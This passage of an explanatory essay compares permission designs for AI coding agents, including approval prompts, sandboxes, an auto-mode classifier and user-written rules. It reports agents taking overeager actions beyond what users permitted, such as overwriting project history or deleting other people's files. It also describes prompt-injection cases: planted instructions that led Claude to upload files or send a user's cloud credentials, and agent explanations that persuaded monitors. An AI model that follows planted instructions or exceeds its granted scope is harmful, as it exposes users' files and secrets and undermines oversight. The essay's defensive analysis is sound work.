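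The prompts also left out one channel, code that runs before the user has agreed to anything. Outsiders reported three vulnerabilities of this kind. In the simplest, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command. Claude Code ran it at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so reading the later prompts carefully would not have helped.

### How closely people read the prompts

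Users approved about 93% of prompts by Anthropic's count in early 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users were inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands if 5 in 1,000 were harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't agree to everything, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

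Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. This may explain why so few refused, but it doesn't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout. The results also favoured a change that Anthropic was making to its product.

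Many users avoid the burden of answering prompts from a very fine model by switching to a very coarse one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. One common kind of rule allows every command that begins with `python`. A Python script can do almost anything, so this rule groups harmless and dangerous commands together and allows them all, which makes the model unsound.

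*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that users tend to widen such permissions over time, and that only two of the systems it examined offered any way to narrow them. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and how tired or busy they were.

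### Permission lists on phones

Early Android phones showed far fewer prompts. When someone installed an app, the phone listed everything the app might do, such as sending text messages that cost money, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and ran a laboratory experiment to study how people used these lists. Egelman (2012), who worked on the study, reported that 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant.

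Asking less often is therefore not enough to make people read the prompts. The permission list appeared before the user had seen the app do anything, and the user had to decide on every future use of a permission at once.

In 2015, Android 6 began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, and let people refuse one permission and still use the app. A request for the microphone could appear when the user pressed "record", which gave them some basis for judging it. But the phone usually saved the answer, so one approval still covered later uses that the user might not expect. Later versions added choices such as allowing access only once. Claude Code also asks for approval at the time of use, but a long coding session can produce hundreds of prompts.

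### Asking only at the edge of a sandbox

In October 2025, Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code. The operating system prevents the agent, and any program it starts, from changing files outside the project's folder. A proxy outside the sandbox lets them connect only to approved internet domains. The user gets an approval prompt only when the agent tries to cross one of these limits. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts by 84%.

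The sandbox merges all commands that stay inside it into one group that needs no approval. For changes to files elsewhere on the computer, this merging is sound as long as the operating system enforces the limit, regardless of how a command is worded or what the agent intends. The sandbox does not protect the project's own folder, where the agent can still delete a day's work without asking for approval.

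A limit on the network can itself be too coarse. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that was allowed to connect to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. A security researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files through that connection to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked only the domain, so it allowed uploads to any customer's account as well as ordinary requests to the model. Anthropic now says that approving a domain grants access to every function the domain offers. It fixed the problem by letting through only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

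### A classifier in place of the user

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model decides whether to allow most commands in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for many customers in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in it on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier checks an agent's actions. Routine actions such as reading files need no check. For other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, blocking when in doubt, and then reasons more carefully about any action it would block. If an action is refused, the agent looks for another way to do its task. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

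The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, which is how its monitors failed in the Mythos 5 incident. It also removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. With both restored, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

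| Test set | Error | After the quick check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check removes most false alarms but increases misses. The 17% figure is rough because it represents about 9 of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

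### Why the measured error rates differ

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with 128 requests for work such as restarting services and deleting old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the targets, the possible damage or the level of risk vague. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. On the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the rest.

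These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, as Ji and colleagues point out, because the two tests sampled different cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues instead chose requests that were hard to interpret. Anthropic also calculated its false-alarm rate over ordinary tool calls, most of which are easy to approve, whereas Ji and colleagues counted only actions that changed something.

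The tests also depend on who decides what the user permitted. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. The agents' permission checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. But of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, a restriction the request had not mentioned.

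Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. (The 67% and the earlier 54% come from the same 24 actions, so repeated runs vary considerably.) They also tried giving nine language models more information about each action:

| Information about the action | Misses with the original request | Misses with the scope stated |
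|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 58% | 9% |
| Also the tools' results | 62% | 2% |
| Also each target's owner and status | 59% | 1% |

Knowing who owns a file helps only if the checker also knows whose files the agent may delete. Adding detail about the agent's actions therefore didn't help on average until the model of the user's permission was equally detailed. The improvement is probably larger than users would see in practice, because Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key, and few users would state their permissions so completely.

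### Rules that users write by consequence

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It reports that users of commercial agents must often choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they can't inspect or control. A possible middle level is to let users set a few general rules in advance that describe actions by what they do.

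Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

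One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a language model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
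|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but blocked less overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the model-review group (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The time they saved was not statistically significant either.

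Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. "Ask" works like the undecided result in the games of de Alfaro and colleagues, because it leaves the case to be examined in more detail later. At that later examination, participants approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 and an "allow" rule had permitted 15.

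The categories were part of the reason participants chose "ask". Three of them contained both necessary actions and overreach, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for the whole category. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where every action in the test was overreach. Deferring that decision was reasonable, because they did not know which actions were coming.

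The experiment compared whole designs, so it cannot show why people who wrote rules approved more when prompted. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar among the participants originally assigned at random. The simulation involved no real money or data.

A working version would also need software to match tools to consequences. Yan's software uses a language model to classify each tool from its description. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools a rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It classifies each tool as a whole, so it cannot distinguish harmless from harmful calls to the same tool.

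Other researchers try to learn the rules from the user's decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used a user study to build an assistant that predicts whether a person would share particular data. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built a system for comparing permission assistants and tested six of them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. They found that users' decisions could greatly improve security and that AI help could reduce the effort, but no design was best in every setting. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and as Yan notes, a rule that suits one case may not fit the next. Ngo's method carries the same risk because it applies one decision to every similar edge of an attack graph.

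### A thousand actions under three designs

The reported rates allow a rough comparison. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a long session that would all have needed approval under Claude Code's original rule, and 5 of them are harmful. The user could judge all 1,000, only those that leave the sandbox, or only those the classifier flags.

The result depends on the user's attention. Suppose a reviewer who gets tired stops 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's study, while a careful reviewer always stops 90%. The 90% figure is an assumption not based on any study. Suppose also that the five harmful actions are spread evenly through the session and all leave the sandbox. The classifier has Anthropic's rates of 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses, so it flags about 4 harmless actions and 4 harmful ones.

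| Who decides | Prompts | Share of prompts that concern harmful actions | Harmful actions stopped, tiring reviewer | Harmful actions stopped, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, on every action | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| User, on sandbox exits | 160 | 3% | 0.4 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| User, on the classifier's flags | 8 | 51% | 0.7 of 5 | 3.7 of 5 |
| Classifier alone | 0 | Not applicable | 4.2 of 5 | 4.2 of 5 |

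Reducing the prompts from 1,000 to 8 prevents less than half an additional harmful action for the reviewer who tires. Letting the classifier's refusals stand, as auto mode normally does, helps far more. A user who judges every action must stop more than 83% of the harmful ones to do better than the classifier. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check each action, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

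The table probably underestimates how well a person would do with only eight prompts, half of them for harmful actions. In Yan's study, people who judged 18 plainly worded actions, seven of which were overreach, blocked about 60% of the overreach. At that rate, the user would stop about 2.5 of the 5 harmful actions by reviewing the classifier's flags. Yan's tasks and participants differed too much from Anthropic's to show that fewer or clearer prompts caused the better result.

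The classifier's advantage also depends on the requests. At the rates Ji and colleagues measured, it would stop only 1.5 of the 5 harmful actions and block about 317 harmless ones. Those rates come from deliberately vague requests, so they overstate the errors in an ordinary session. People might also do worse on such requests than on the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

The sandbox looks weak in the table because the user can approve every exit. If it blocked every exit with no approval prompt, it would stop all five harmful actions, along with 155 harmless ones. A limit the user can't override also works when the user makes the mistake. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt with instructions for Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. A classifier that checks for user consent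 would have found it in the prompt. Blocking the connection, or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the leak.
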